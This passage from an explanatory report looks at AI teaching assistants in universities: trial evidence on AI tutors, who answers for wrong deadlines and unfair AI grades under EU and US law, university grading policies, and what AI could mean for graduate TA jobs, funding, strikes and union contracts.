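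About two thirds of the teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for materials such as notes, homework and exams, and the median conversation contained just two prompts. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revised the materials while weaker ones used them unchanged, but the researchers did not watch lessons or examine the materials, so this is a guess. Barshay also points out in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026) that teachers without the assistant could use other AI tools, so the trial did not compare teaching with AI to teaching without it.

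The Turkish result comes from schoolchildren and their regular teachers, and a university TA usually has less control over a course. It still matters for a department that expects AI to make up for inexperienced TAs, because the students who were worse off were those whose teachers seemed to need the most help.

### Adding an AI TA or replacing the human ones

A trial that adds AI to a course with TAs answers a different question from one that replaces the TAs. Suppose a course would get these average exam marks:

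| Who helps the students | Average exam mark |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 |
| TAs | 70 |
| An AI TA | 66 |
| TAs and an AI TA | 72 |

Adding the AI TA to a course with human TAs would raise marks by 2, but replacing the human TAs with it would lower marks by 4. Giving it to a course that never had TAs would raise marks by 6. An accurate trial of adding the AI TA could therefore lead a department to replace its human TAs, which would lower marks.

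The Maryland and 19-university trials added AI to courses that otherwise ran much as before. At Harvard, the AI replaced one class for each student, but the course and its staff stayed. None of the university trials described here ran a course for a term without its TAs. Trials in schools were similar. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) reviews four randomised trials, and in three of them AI supported people instead of replacing them.

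The closest test of whether AI can replace teaching assistants took place outside any course. For *StudentBench* (2026), Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues at the company Handshake AI gave each of 2,383 participants an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or videos on unrelated subjects. Most of those invited were aged 18 to 23. Before and after the hour, participants worked without a tutor on questions like those in the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants.

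Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos and by 0.58 points less than those with human tutors. The likely range for the difference between AI and human tutors ran from 2.18 points worse to 1.03 points better for AI. The researchers had decided to count the two as equivalent if this range stayed within 4.09 points either way, which it did. That margin is generous, since it is two thirds of the 6.15-point gain from AI tutoring. The actual range is more informative, and it is still consistent with AI tutors falling short of human tutors by about a third of that gain. When the researchers analysed the maths and verbal questions separately, AI met the standard for equivalence only on the maths questions.

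The difference in cost is clearer. One small open-weight model met the overall standard and cost about 7 cents for the hour. The researchers estimated that a human tutor would cost $75, but even a TA paid $20 an hour would cost about 300 times as much as the model.

*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three randomised trials, with 281 participants, that compared AI and human tutors in teaching surgical skills to medical students. One found no significant difference, and another found that students performed better with AI. Like the GRE sessions, these trials involved a narrow skill and a set period of practice.

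They therefore test tutoring only once the student has sat down to work. Northcutt and colleagues also excluded sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs, but a TA on a real course has to help those students too. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two trials in which some primary school pupils were given an AI reading program to use on their own, while others also had a person whose job was to keep them engaged, not to teach. Nearly half of the children working alone never used the program, even though they had time set aside for it. At KAIST, half of the students never used the AI TA either, although university students should manage better than young children.

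### What TAs add in small groups

A Stanford experiment suggests what a course could lose without TAs. In spring 2026, Duchi and colleagues randomly split an introductory probability class of 80 students in half. One half had normal graded homework and optional weekly sections. The other half did the same homework ungraded and met each week in groups of four, usually with a TA. At these meetings, each student solved a new version of a homework problem at the board without notes. For example, a homework problem about the chance of a flush in poker might become one about the chance of holding a long suit in bridge. The TA gave credit for preparation and effort, not for correct answers.

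On the final exam, students in the small groups scored 11.4 percentage points higher, after adjusting for scores on a first-day test. The effect on the midterm was 14.9 points. These gains are large, but they come from one course and the 66 students who agreed to share their data. Students in the small groups had to attend, while the others could skip their sections, so some of the benefit may come from extra time spent on probability. The experiment didn't include AI-led groups, so it can't show that the TA had to be human.

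The groups need many TAs. A TA working ten hours a week ran four of them, enough for 16 students, so a course of 400 would need 25 TAs. Duchi and colleagues estimate that to run these groups, a university needs fewer than four students for every weekly hour of TA time. Stanford has 1.5 to 2, but the University of California, San Diego has about 4, which leaves no time for preparation. Some of the TAs' hours were available because they no longer graded. A department that automates grading could also use the time it saves to run groups, but only if it keeps its TAs.

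### Courses that have no TAs

Many courses have no TAs to replace. Without an AI TA, their students have to wait for the instructor, ask a classmate or use a general chatbot. Goel made this case for AI TAs in a talk quoted on Computational Complexity. He pointed to online courses that attract 100,000 students and lose at least 90% of them, which he blamed on the lack of teaching assistance and personal attention. But many people join a free course without intending to finish it, so better help would not keep every student enrolled.

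For a course without TAs, the gain of 6.15 points over no tutoring in *StudentBench* is more relevant than the narrow gap between AI and people. An AI TA can help these students if it is better than what they have now, even if it is not as good as a person.

But the students who need help most may not ask for it. A chatbot can avoid that problem by messaging students first. Meyer, Page and colleagues found in *Let's Chat* that such messages, sent by an older kind of chatbot without generative AI, raised final grades in large university courses and led more students to use support such as tutoring. If a course has no tutoring to recommend, the instructor could still have the AI TA send each student a weekly practice question and require at least one attempt.

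Access to an AI TA can also harm learning if it gives out solutions. One that offers only hints will not stop students who want to copy, since they can already get solutions from ChatGPT, but it gives the others a safer place to ask. A university that isn't sure whether its AI TA helps can test it by introducing it in half of a course's sections one term before the rest and giving every section the same supervised exam.

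## Responsibility for wrong answers and unfair grades

Even an AI TA that teaches well will sometimes give a student a wrong deadline or an unfair grade. Someone then has to explain the error, correct it and make up for the harm it caused. The two hypothetical cases below are set at a university whose courses have instructors but no human TAs.

### A wrong deadline

Ines asks when her project is due, and the AI TA gives her the Monday deadline from an outdated syllabus. The instructor had moved the deadline to the Friday before, in a lecture she missed. She submits on Monday and loses 30 marks out of 100, 10 for each day late.

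This error is easy to explain if the university keeps a log of Ines's question, the passage the software found and the reply it gave. The instructor can cancel the penalty in a minute and search the log for other students who got the same answer. But Ines has to complain first, and she may instead accept the penalty because she thinks it was her own fault for missing the lecture.

A human TA who relied on the syllabus would have made the same mistake, though one who attended the lecture would have avoided it. If the TA had said "Monday" after class, Ines would have had no record of it.

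The university might argue that students should check deadlines for themselves. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024. Its chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but another page of its website said he couldn't. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay about C$800. A small-claims decision about an airline doesn't bind universities, but the reasoning fits Ines's case well. She had no reason to doubt the university's own assistant, and checking the syllabus would only have confirmed the wrong date.

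### A lost scholarship

Callum has a scholarship worth $10,000 a year, which he keeps as long as his grades average at least 3.5 out of 4. An AI grader takes 8 marks off his statistics exam because he used a valid method that the reference solution didn't mention. The exam counts for 40% of the course, so his course mark falls from 88 to 84.8 and his grade from B+ (3.3) to B (3.0). This lowers his average over ten courses from 3.51 to 3.48, and he loses the scholarship.

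The software can generate an explanation for the deduction, but the instructor still has to read Callum's answer, because a model's explanation doesn't always match its mark, as happened at KAUST. Restoring the 8 marks is simple, but the scholarship office controls the award and may already have given the money to someone else. The company that supplied the model has no direct relationship with Callum, and its contract with the university may limit what it has to pay. Callum bears the loss unless the university finds another $10,000.

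A human TA might have missed the unusual method too, and would not have repaid the scholarship either. But Callum could have shown the TA his working, and the TA might have seen the mistake at once. In a course of 600 students where 5% appeal, ten TAs would each handle three appeals about exams they had graded. Without TAs, all 30 appeals would go to an instructor who may not have read any of the exams.

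### What the law requires

Five laws bear on these cases, but two of them do not yet apply in full:

| Law | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | AI that evaluates learning outcomes | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions made solely by automated means | In force since 2018 |
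| US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) | Students' education records | In force since 1974 |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0201 | Teaching at public community colleges | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Automated decisions about education, jobs, housing and other services | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, which would normally include an AI exam grader. A system that only answers questions about deadlines is not in that class. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in education is high-risk, and the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. A university that uses a high-risk grader will have to tell students about it, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people with the authority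 to oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them by 16 months, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirm.

Until then, the GDPR gives students in the EU their main protection against automated grades. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. These probably include a grade that ends a scholarship, but not a homework mark. The article allows exceptions, such as when a student explicitly consents, but the student can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

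A university can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve" on every grade. According to EU regulators' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Arguing that the scholarship office made the final decision may not work either. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied on it heavily. A court could apply the same reasoning to Callum's exam grade, even if a person signed the letter ending his scholarship.

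In the United States, FERPA lets students see their education records and ask for corrections to inaccurate ones. A student could ask to correct a mark of 84 that was entered as 48, but couldn't use the law to argue that they deserved a higher mark. The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that students can't sue under FERPA.

FERPA affects which software a university can use. A university may share student records with an outside company that does work its own staff would otherwise do, as long as the university keeps direct control over how the company uses them. An instructor who pastes a named student's essay into a personal chatbot account is unlikely to meet that condition. The University of Kentucky (2025) therefore tells staff not to give student records to AI tools that it hasn't vetted and approved, and Robert Morris University (2026) applies its AI rules to grading even on personal devices.

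### Illinois and Colorado

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201* requires a qualified faculty member to teach each community college course and prohibits the course from replacing that person with AI "as the sole source of instruction for students". Faculty may still use AI to "augment" their teaching. An earlier version of the bill, *HB1859*, had no "sole source" wording and barred courses from using AI in place of a primary instructor.

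Mike Porfirio, who sponsored the bill in the state senate, said it would protect teachers' jobs and that AI is "a tool, not a teacher". The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Porfirio works to shield students, teachers from artificial intelligence instructors* reports that California passed a similar law in 2024. But the Illinois act doesn't mention grading or TAs. A college could automate every TA task and still comply, as long as a faculty member taught the course. The act also doesn't apply to universities, which employ most graduate TAs.

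Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains. A narrower law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), replaced it in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date.

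The new law covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision, including one about access to an education opportunity. It excludes routine academic administration that doesn't influence such a decision, so it almost certainly doesn't cover Ines's late penalty. Callum's case is less clear. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft from the Colorado Department of Law, treats ending a scholarship as a covered decision. But its examples involve software that makes or influences the award decision directly, and Callum's scholarship ended because software had graded an exam months earlier. The grade did change the outcome, but the university could argue that grading is separate and routine.

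If the law does cover Callum, the university must tell him within 30 days what part the software played. He can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft would require an answer within 45 days from a trained reviewer who didn't make the original decision and doesn't use AI for the review. The university would also have to postpone the loss of his scholarship until the review is finished, where possible. This would help Callum a great deal, because correcting his grade after he had lost the money would be of little use to him.

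These rights have several weaknesses. The law requires the correction of factual errors in the data behind a score, but not of the score itself. A university covered by FERPA can use its existing correction and appeal procedures if they give students a reasonable way to ask for reconsideration. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so Callum couldn't sue under them.

The rules may also change before they take effect. The Department of Law revised its draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least a year's delay on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. He also quotes the department's promise to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which are unlikely to include one wrongly graded exam.

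### What universities allow

Many universities set stricter limits on AI grading than these laws do. The University of Utah's *Guidelines for Responsible Use of AI in Grading* allow AI to suggest scores and draft comments. They do not allow it to be the main or only grader, or to assign a final grade without human review. Instructors must first compare the system's grades with human grades on a sample of work, then check the system throughout the term.

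Under Utah's rules, Callum's syllabus would have to say that AI will help with grading and explain how students can ask for human review. His instructor must be able to explain the final grade, and he could request a full review and use the normal appeals process. Where feasible, students should also be able to ask for grading without AI.

Utah also requires instructors to remove names, student numbers and other identifying details before giving any student work to an AI system, even an approved one. This goes further than FERPA requires and would make it harder for a model to treat students differently because of who they are. But it adds work for every essay that mentions, say, a workplace or an illness, and Utah suggests that some personal assignments may be unsuitable for AI grading.

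The wording of a review rule determines what the reviewer must read. Utah requires the instructor or a designated grader to review the AI's "outputs", while Aspen University's *Faculty Handbook* for 2026–27 requires faculty to review "the underlying work". An instructor who read only the AI's comment on Callum's exam could find it sensible and approve the mark. The instructor would have to read Callum's answer to see that his method was valid.

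Other policies leave more to individuals. Under George Mason University's *AI Guidelines for Instructors*, faculty are accountable for all teaching decisions and should disclose their use of AI in grading. At Yeshiva University, an instructor's stated policy overrides the undergraduate AI policy, so the rules can vary between classes. In May 2026, California State University Channel Islands was still debating whether AI-assisted grading is morally acceptable at all, a question Flores, Cline and colleagues (2026) asked that month in *AI-Assisted Grading in Higher Education*.

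Rules about grading don't help Ines, who got a wrong answer to a question. United States University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* is broader, requiring notice, correction, complaint and appeal procedures for any "high-impact" AI that students use. A student can lose as many marks from being told the wrong deadline as from a bad grader, but a university might not classify a chatbot that answers course questions as high-impact.

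### What happened when students complained

The best-known complaint so far was about teaching materials. In 2025 Ella Stapleton, a student at Northeastern University in Boston, found a leftover instruction to ChatGPT in her business professor's lecture notes. The course barred students from unauthorised use of AI. According to The New York Times, she filed a formal complaint and asked for a refund of her tuition for the course, just over $8,000. After several meetings, the university refused.

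The newspaper also described a student at Southern New Hampshire University who found her professor's exchange with ChatGPT among the comments on her work. The exchange included a request for feedback on her essay. The professor said she had read the essay and used ChatGPT only as a guide, which the university allowed. The student later transferred. In Britain, The Guardian reported that students at the University of Staffordshire had complained about a coding course with AI-generated slides and voice-overs. The university said the course had met its academic standards.

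These press reports can't show how common such complaints are, and none of the three students or groups proved that AI had produced a wrong grade. They objected mainly to paying for human teaching and getting something else, or to a rule that bound students but not staff. In February 2026, the academic senate of a California community college addressed the second objection in its *Statement on Faculty Use of Artificial Intelligence in Grading and Feedback*, arguing that academic integrity binds faculty as well as students (Ramey, Blasberg and colleagues, 2026). Telling students about AI in advance would probably have prevented some of the anger, but it doesn't give them a way to challenge a grade.

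### What an instructor of record needs

The simplest way to assign responsibility is to put one person in charge, so that students know whom to complain to. Most courses already have an instructor of record. The City University of New York's union contract, as quoted by the teachers' union AFT (2026), requires this person to be a member of the instructional staff. The instructor still needs enough time, information and power to act on a complaint.

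Suppose an instructor has two eight-hour days to approve 600 exam grades. If a proper review takes 5 minutes, the instructor can check 192 exams and has to approve the other 408 unread. A university could openly accept the risk of errors and have the instructor check a sample. It should not then claim that the instructor reviewed every grade, or treat the instructor as careless for missing an error in an exam they had no time to read.

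For the exams they check, instructors need the student's work, the rubric, and the machine's mark and reasons. They also need to know how the system did in the department's trial and for which kinds of work it was unreliable. California's new rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, include a useful test of human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to businesses above certain thresholds, so most universities fall outside them, but a university could adopt the test itself.

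An instructor who finds a serious fault must be able to delay the release of grades or stop using the system, as well as edit marks. A part-time teacher on a one-term contract may not dare to do that if the department bought the software to save money. Colorado's August draft would require reviewers to be free from steering by senior management and protected from retaliation. Without such protection, the instructor may serve mainly as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

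Even a well-supported instructor shouldn't decide every appeal. An instructor who has approved a machine's grade may be reluctant to admit it was wrong, so a colleague who hasn't seen that grade would be a better judge. Human TAs have an advantage here, because an instructor who reviews a TA's grade is usually seeing the work for the first time.

The instructor also can't compensate a student for most losses. Only the university can keep Callum's scholarship open during his appeal, or pay it from other funds if he wins too late. The university could also promise to honour any deadline that its AI TA gives a student, unless the student knew the deadline was wrong. Both policies would cost little if errors are as rare as the university believes.

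### The argument that machines are easier to audit

Supporters of automated grading can reply that human grading isn't very accountable either. A tired TA who marks 60 lab reports in an evening may leave no record of why one lost 5 marks and another lost 3, and may not remember a week later. A machine grader can store the rubric, the prompt, the model version, the student's answer and the stated reasons for every mark. The university can also run it again, change one detail of an answer to see what happens, or test it for bias on hundreds of exams, which it can't do with the TA.

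Records are most useful when the same fault affects many students. Once the instructor discovers that the software penalised Callum's method, they can search the other 599 exams for it and correct every affected grade. If ten TAs had graded the exams, some might have accepted the method and others might not have, and students who didn't appeal would probably never find out.

England had an extreme example in 2020. The government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and the regulator used a statistical formula to help set A-level grades, which decide university places. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had recommended. The regulator published its method, so critics could quickly show that it favoured small classes, which were more common in private schools. After protests, the government dropped the formula's grades within four days. If thousands of teachers had each been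 slightly too harsh, nobody could have found and reversed the errors so quickly. But the formula was much simpler than a language model, and a single unfair exam mark would not cause public protests.

A log also doesn't make a model's grading repeatable. The model may mark the same exam differently on another run, and its provider may withdraw it before the student appeals. The log would still show the model's mark and its written reasons, though those reasons may not be what produced the mark.

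The supporters are right that a university can audit a machine grader more thoroughly than a human one, and Colorado's law will help by requiring organisations to keep records of covered decisions for at least three years. But the university still has to pay someone to check those records for unfair grading and give that person the power to change grades. This expense uses up some of the money it saved by not employing TAs.

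## Jobs, funding and training of graduate students

Automating TA work saves a university money mainly by reducing the hours it pays for. Most of the people who would lose hours are its own graduate students, many of whom rely on the job to pay rent and tuition. The effect on them depends more on what the university does with the freed time than on how well the software grades.

### How many people do the job

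The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 121,290 university and college TAs in May 2021, leaving out graduate students who taught whole courses. Their median pay was $38,040 a year, and a tenth of them earned $22,730 or less. *Teaching Assistants, Postsecondary*, a careers page that restates the Bureau's data, gives more recent figures of about 155,000 TAs and a median of $44,930.

The page also gives the Bureau's projection for 2024 to 2034, which starts from a larger count. The Bureau expects jobs to grow by 3.1%, from 193,600 to 199,600, an average of 600 new jobs a year. It also expects 24,600 openings a year. Nearly all the openings would come from people leaving, often because they have finished their degrees. A university can therefore shrink its TA workforce quickly without dismissing anyone.

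Projections like this are a weak guide to what AI will do. Singulariki, a website that compares occupations with how people use Anthropic's Claude, puts TAs at the 64th percentile for overlap between their tasks and AI's, but warns that overlap doesn't predict job losses. The Bureau's newer projections, in *Employment Projections* (2026), run to 2035.

For universities, the post is also a way of paying for doctorates. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, asks people who complete a research doctorate what their main source of support was. In NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, 20.4% of the 51,407 people who answered for 2024 named a teaching assistantship. The share varies widely by field:

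| Field | Teaching | Research assistantships and traineeships | Fellowships and grants | Own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 63.1% | 15.8% | 15.4% | 4.1% |
| Humanities | 39.6% | 2.1% | 36.9% | 18.0% |
| Social sciences | 33.6% | 15.4% | 32.2% | 14.9% |
| Physical sciences | 24.4% | 54.9% | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| Computer science | 15.9% | 57.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| Biology and biomedicine | 12.8% | 40.3% | 35.2% | 9.2% |
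| Engineering | 10.3% | 60.6% | 20.0% | 5.3% |

An engineering student who loses a TA post may find a professor whose research grant can fund them, but a history student probably won't, because research assistantships hardly exist in the humanities.

The fields that depend most on TA posts aren't the ones where machine grading works best. Machine grading has worked best so far on programming exams, and computer science pays for most of its doctorates through research. Mathematics relies on teaching to fund its students more than any other field in the table, and models have graded its proofs and exams badly. This gives mathematics students only limited protection, because many of them help first-year students with calculus and mark routine exercises, which are easier to automate.

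The figures for current students are a little higher. According to NCSES's *Primary mechanism of support for full-time graduate students*, teaching was the main source of support for 23.5% of full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health in 2024 (64,466 students), and for 22,115 master's students. International students depend on teaching more than Americans do. Among new doctorate recipients, 23.3% of those on temporary visas had lived mainly on teaching, compared with 18.9% of citizens and permanent residents. In computer science, the shares were 19.3% and 10.4%. One likely reason is that many American fellowships are open only to citizens and permanent residents.

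Britain separates funding from teaching more clearly. Its public research councils pay the doctoral students they fund a stipend, at least £20,780 in 2025–26, whether or not they teach. Universities usually pay doctoral students extra, by the hour, for teaching, though some also offer studentships that require it. A student on a research council stipend who lost TA work would lose a second income, which can matter a great deal, but would still have the stipend to support them while they finished the degree.

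### A course with eight TAs

A department can automate many of its TAs' tasks without cutting any posts, because it doesn't hire TAs by the task. An American TA usually works a fixed number of hours a week for a term, and the university may have promised the post years earlier, when it admitted the student. The job also includes work that debates about AI rarely mention. O*NET OnLine's *Teaching Assistants, Postsecondary*, an entry in a US government database of occupations, rates communicating with supervisors, colleagues and subordinates as the most important activity, ahead of teaching.

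Suppose a course of 400 students employs eight TAs for 15 hours a week each. Software takes over most of the written work, and the TAs check samples, handle appeals and answer the questions it passes on:

| Work | Hours a week now | Hours a week with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grading and comments | 50 | 15 |
| Online questions | 20 | 5 |
| 16 sections of two hours | 32 | 32 |
| Office hours | 8 | 8 |
| Preparation and meetings | 10 | 10 |
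| Total | 120 | 70 |

This is an optimistic example. At Princeton, AI drafts of comments saved TAs no time at all. But if the software did free 50 hours a week, the department could use them in three ways:

| Choice | TAs | What changes for students |
|---|---|---|
| Same staff, more service | 8 | Fuller comments, faster replies and marked practice exercises |
| Fewer staff | 5 | The same sections, with each TA leading three or four instead of two |
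| More live teaching | 8 | Sections of 12 or 13 instead of 25, and 18 more office hours a week |

A department that makes no decision will probably keep the same staff and provide more service. Each TA saves about six hours a week, but in small pieces that are easily filled with longer comments or the TA's own research. Funding promises also favor keeping the same staff, because a university that has guaranteed a student five years of support has to find work for that student.

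A budget deficit, a fall in enrolment or a large pay rise gives a department a reason to employ five TAs instead of eight, and the saving shows up in the accounts at once. The drawbacks are harder to see. A TA with four sections has less time to learn which students are struggling, and a course with five TAs has less cover when one falls ill.

Moving TAs into live teaching takes the most effort, because it requires finding 16 more rooms, rewriting the timetable and training TAs who may grade carefully but be nervous about leading discussions. The best argument for it is the large gain in exam scores when Stanford's TAs ran small groups. But at Stanford's rate of ten TA hours for 16 students, the 50 freed hours would cover only 80 of the 400 students. A strong union contract would also help, because a university that has to pay eight TAs anyway has a reason to use them where software is weakest.

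The second choice seems the most likely if the department is under financial pressure. It would also be the least noticeable, since three of the eight TAs might graduate in the summer and the department could choose not to replace them.

### Whether AI has already removed posts

Evidence that universities have cut TA posts because of AI is thin. The public disputes so far concern fears, proposals and contract clauses, and none involves a named department that replaced a known number of TAs with software. At KAIST, where an AI TA answered thousands of questions, all eight human TAs stayed.

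Universities have cut spending on staff and doctoral students for reasons other than AI, and these cuts can easily be mistaken for its effects. The American Association of University Professors published a critical account of California State University's purchase of 18 months of ChatGPT Edu for $16.9 million during a budget crisis. At the time, the administration of the San Francisco campus was proposing to lay off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track faculty. The purchase angered staff with good reason, but the proposed layoffs came from a budget shortfall and affected professors, so they don't show that ChatGPT took over anyone's work, let alone a TA's. In October 2025, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences cut its planned PhD admissions by more than half for two years, also for financial reasons, which means fewer potential TAs regardless of what AI can do.

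AI could still be reducing posts in a way that is hard to detect. *Artificial University*, a report by Local 34-UNITE HERE, the union for 3,933 clerical and technical workers at Yale, describes what it calls "passive automation", in which an employee leaves, AI absorbs part of the work, and the university doesn't fill the vacancy. The report isn't about TAs, and the union has a stake in the dispute, but the process would work even more easily with TA posts because so many of them fall vacant every year.

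A test of whether AI reduces TA work could compare TA hours per student in courses that adopted an AI TA with hours in similar courses at the same university that didn't. If hours fell only in the courses with AI, the budget alone would be a poor explanation. A before-and-after count of TAs couldn't isolate AI's effect, because budgets and enrolments change too.

### Boston University in 2024

The best-known dispute over AI and TAs began during a strike by about 3,000 graduate workers at Boston University, who walked out on 25 March 2024. They reported earning between $27,000 and $40,000 a year, according to Times Higher Education's *US university suggests AI could help ‘offset’ striking instructors* (2024), and the union wanted $62,000.

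Two days into the strike, Stan Sclaroff, the dean of arts and sciences, sent faculty an email, obtained by Inside Higher Ed (2024), on how to keep courses going. He suggested combining discussion sections, assigning readings, and having students watch a film and write a response. He also suggested using generative AI tools to "give feedback or facilitate 'discussion' on readings or assignments".

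The union posted that the university wanted professors to "use AI to scab for graduate workers". The university replied that neither it nor Sclaroff believed AI could replace its TAs, and called the claim that it planned to do so "patently false". Government Technology's *Mention of AI Help Irks Boston University's Striking Grad Students* (2024) describes the email more fully and quotes the university's statement that AI was one of about a dozen possibilities.

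The email supports the university's claim that it had no plan to replace TAs permanently, since AI takes up only one line in a list of stopgaps that also includes watching a film. But the union still had reason to worry. A substitute that is worse than a TA can undermine a strike if it keeps the course running until the strikers need their pay more than the university needs them. The university's spokesperson said that professors should consider a range of tools, including generative AI, to "offset the absence of a striking teaching assistant".

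The dispute's outcome had more to do with money than with AI. The strike ended that October with a contract that set a minimum stipend of $45,000 for PhD students. In November the university suspended the following year's admissions to a dozen PhD programmes in the humanities and social sciences, which college leaders blamed partly on the cost of the contract.

### Automated grading and strikes

Graduate workers have the most power at the end of term, because a missing grade can stop a student from graduating, keeping a scholarship or starting a job, while a cancelled section does a little harm each week. In 2023, members of Britain's University and College Union refused to mark work at 145 universities, and thousands of students finished their courses without final results. Harvard's graduate workers walked out for 40 days in spring 2026, which "upended late-semester grading", according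 to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Graduate Workers Begin Strike* (2026).

Grading software would weaken the pressure that a strike puts on a university. In the earlier example of 600 exam scripts, testing the software and checking its grades took 66 hours before any appeals, compared with 150 hours of grading by hand. One professor could do the 66 hours of work in two weeks, so a strike that once held up grades for a whole term might delay them by only that long. The delay would be shorter if the department already used the system. The university might also benefit without ever using the software in a strike. If it knew it could release grades without a long delay, it could wait longer before improving its offer.

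A strike is a bad time to introduce an AI grader, because the people who would test it are not working, and a department that skips the test may release hundreds of wrong grades. Professors may also refuse to do strikers' work, with or without software. Rules like Utah's, which require a person to review AI grading, would slow the process, though the instructor could do the review.

Software also replaces less of what students miss when teaching assistants are absent. A week into the graduate student union's second strike of the year, The Harvard Crimson interviewed undergraduates for *Harvard Students Struggle With Loss of Academic Support Amid Graduate Student Strike* (2026). All of them could have used a chatbot. One student in a course on ancient Greece found it hard to keep up with the reading without a section, and another, taking organic chemistry, said he was "missing a deep understanding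 of the topics". Some students met and talked without their section leader. Grading mattered too, and one professor was looking for another way to grade students if the strike went on. But a student said it was "pretty great" that assignments had been postponed.

The interviews suggest that a strike would still hurt a university with perfect grading software, though more slowly, and that much of the strikers' power would then depend on their live teaching. A few interviews can't show how the absence of TAs affected learning.

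### What unions have asked for and won

The teachers' union AFT keeps a list of contract terms on AI, which it last updated in May 2026. They range from a ban on some layoffs to a promise to talk:

| University and staff | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Eastern Illinois University, staff in University Professionals of Illinois | No layoffs or reduced appointments as a "direct result" of generative AI |
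| City University of New York (CUNY), course instructors | Every course has an instructor of record who holds an instructional staff title |
| University of Michigan, library, archive and museum staff | Employees use their own professional judgement about when AI suits their work |
| Oregon State University, faculty | A joint committee meets to discuss generative AI, normally once a year |
| Brown University, postdoctoral researchers | The university tells the union about AI policies that affect working conditions |

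The Eastern Illinois clause, agreed in 2026, offers the strongest job protection of these. It covers reduced appointments as well as layoffs, so the university couldn't keep everyone but halve their hours because of AI. However, it protects only positions that the union represents, and the same wording would have two weaknesses for graduate TAs elsewhere. A dean who cuts posts in a year when the budget falls can say that the budget was the direct cause. And because a TA appointment normally ends after a term or a year, declining to offer another one may not count as a layoff.

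A clause that guaranteed a minimum number of TA hours per enrolled student would be much harder to get around. If the course of 400 students had to keep 0.3 hours per student a week, it would need 120 TA hours a week no matter how much of the work software did. Universities would resist the clause for that reason, and it could force a department to pay for work that students no longer need.

CUNY's clause guarantees that a member of staff is in charge of every course, much as Illinois's law does for community colleges. The clause doesn't cover who grades or answers questions, so it would allow a course with one instructor, an AI TA and no human TAs.

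Joint committees on AI are easier for unions to win because they commit the university to very little. The faculty union at Miami University in Ohio (FAM) says in *AI Protections are Crucial for Student Learning* that it asked the university not to replace faculty or librarians with generative AI, and that the university rejected its wording twice. The 2025 term on the AFT's list instead has a joint committee discuss how to review AI's effects on librarians and the university. AAUP's *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026) recommends outside experts for such committees but warns that a union may end up waiving its right to bargain over new technology. A union that agrees to settle AI questions in a committee could lose the ability to raise them in contract talks, when it has the most power.

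Several disputes that involve graduate students are still open. *Professor Claude?* (Franklin, 2026) reported in September that faculty, graduate students and staff at the University of Pittsburgh were seeking contract protections against AI. Pittsburgh's graduate students had voted to unionise only in November 2024. *Yale labor unions push for AI protections* (Glesby, 2026) described alarm among Yale's unions about the future of human work at the university. The Rutgers faculty union surveyed its members and then proposed an article on technology in late April 2026. According to *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026), the article covers surveillance, transparency and members' say over the technology they use.

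Graduate workers at the University of Chicago will start contract talks in January 2027. In *University of Chicago UE Members Find AI Conference Valuable*, King (2026) quotes a union steward in computer science who names two demands that all members could agree on: the freedom to refuse to use AI, and "the right to have human teachers". The first would let a TA decline to grade with AI, and the second would stop the university from replacing the TA with AI. If the union won only the first, the university might still gradually eliminate TA jobs.

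### AI in Harvard's strikes

AI was not a main issue in Harvard's two graduate strikes of 2026. The union, which represents more than 4,000 student workers, had three main demands, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Graduate Student Union to Strike for Second Time This Year* (2026): higher pay and benefits, protections for workers who aren't US citizens, and an independent process for complaints of harassment and discrimination. A letter from the university in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Graduate Student Union Authorizes Another Strike* (2026) said the union had confirmed that a second strike would be about the same issues as the first.

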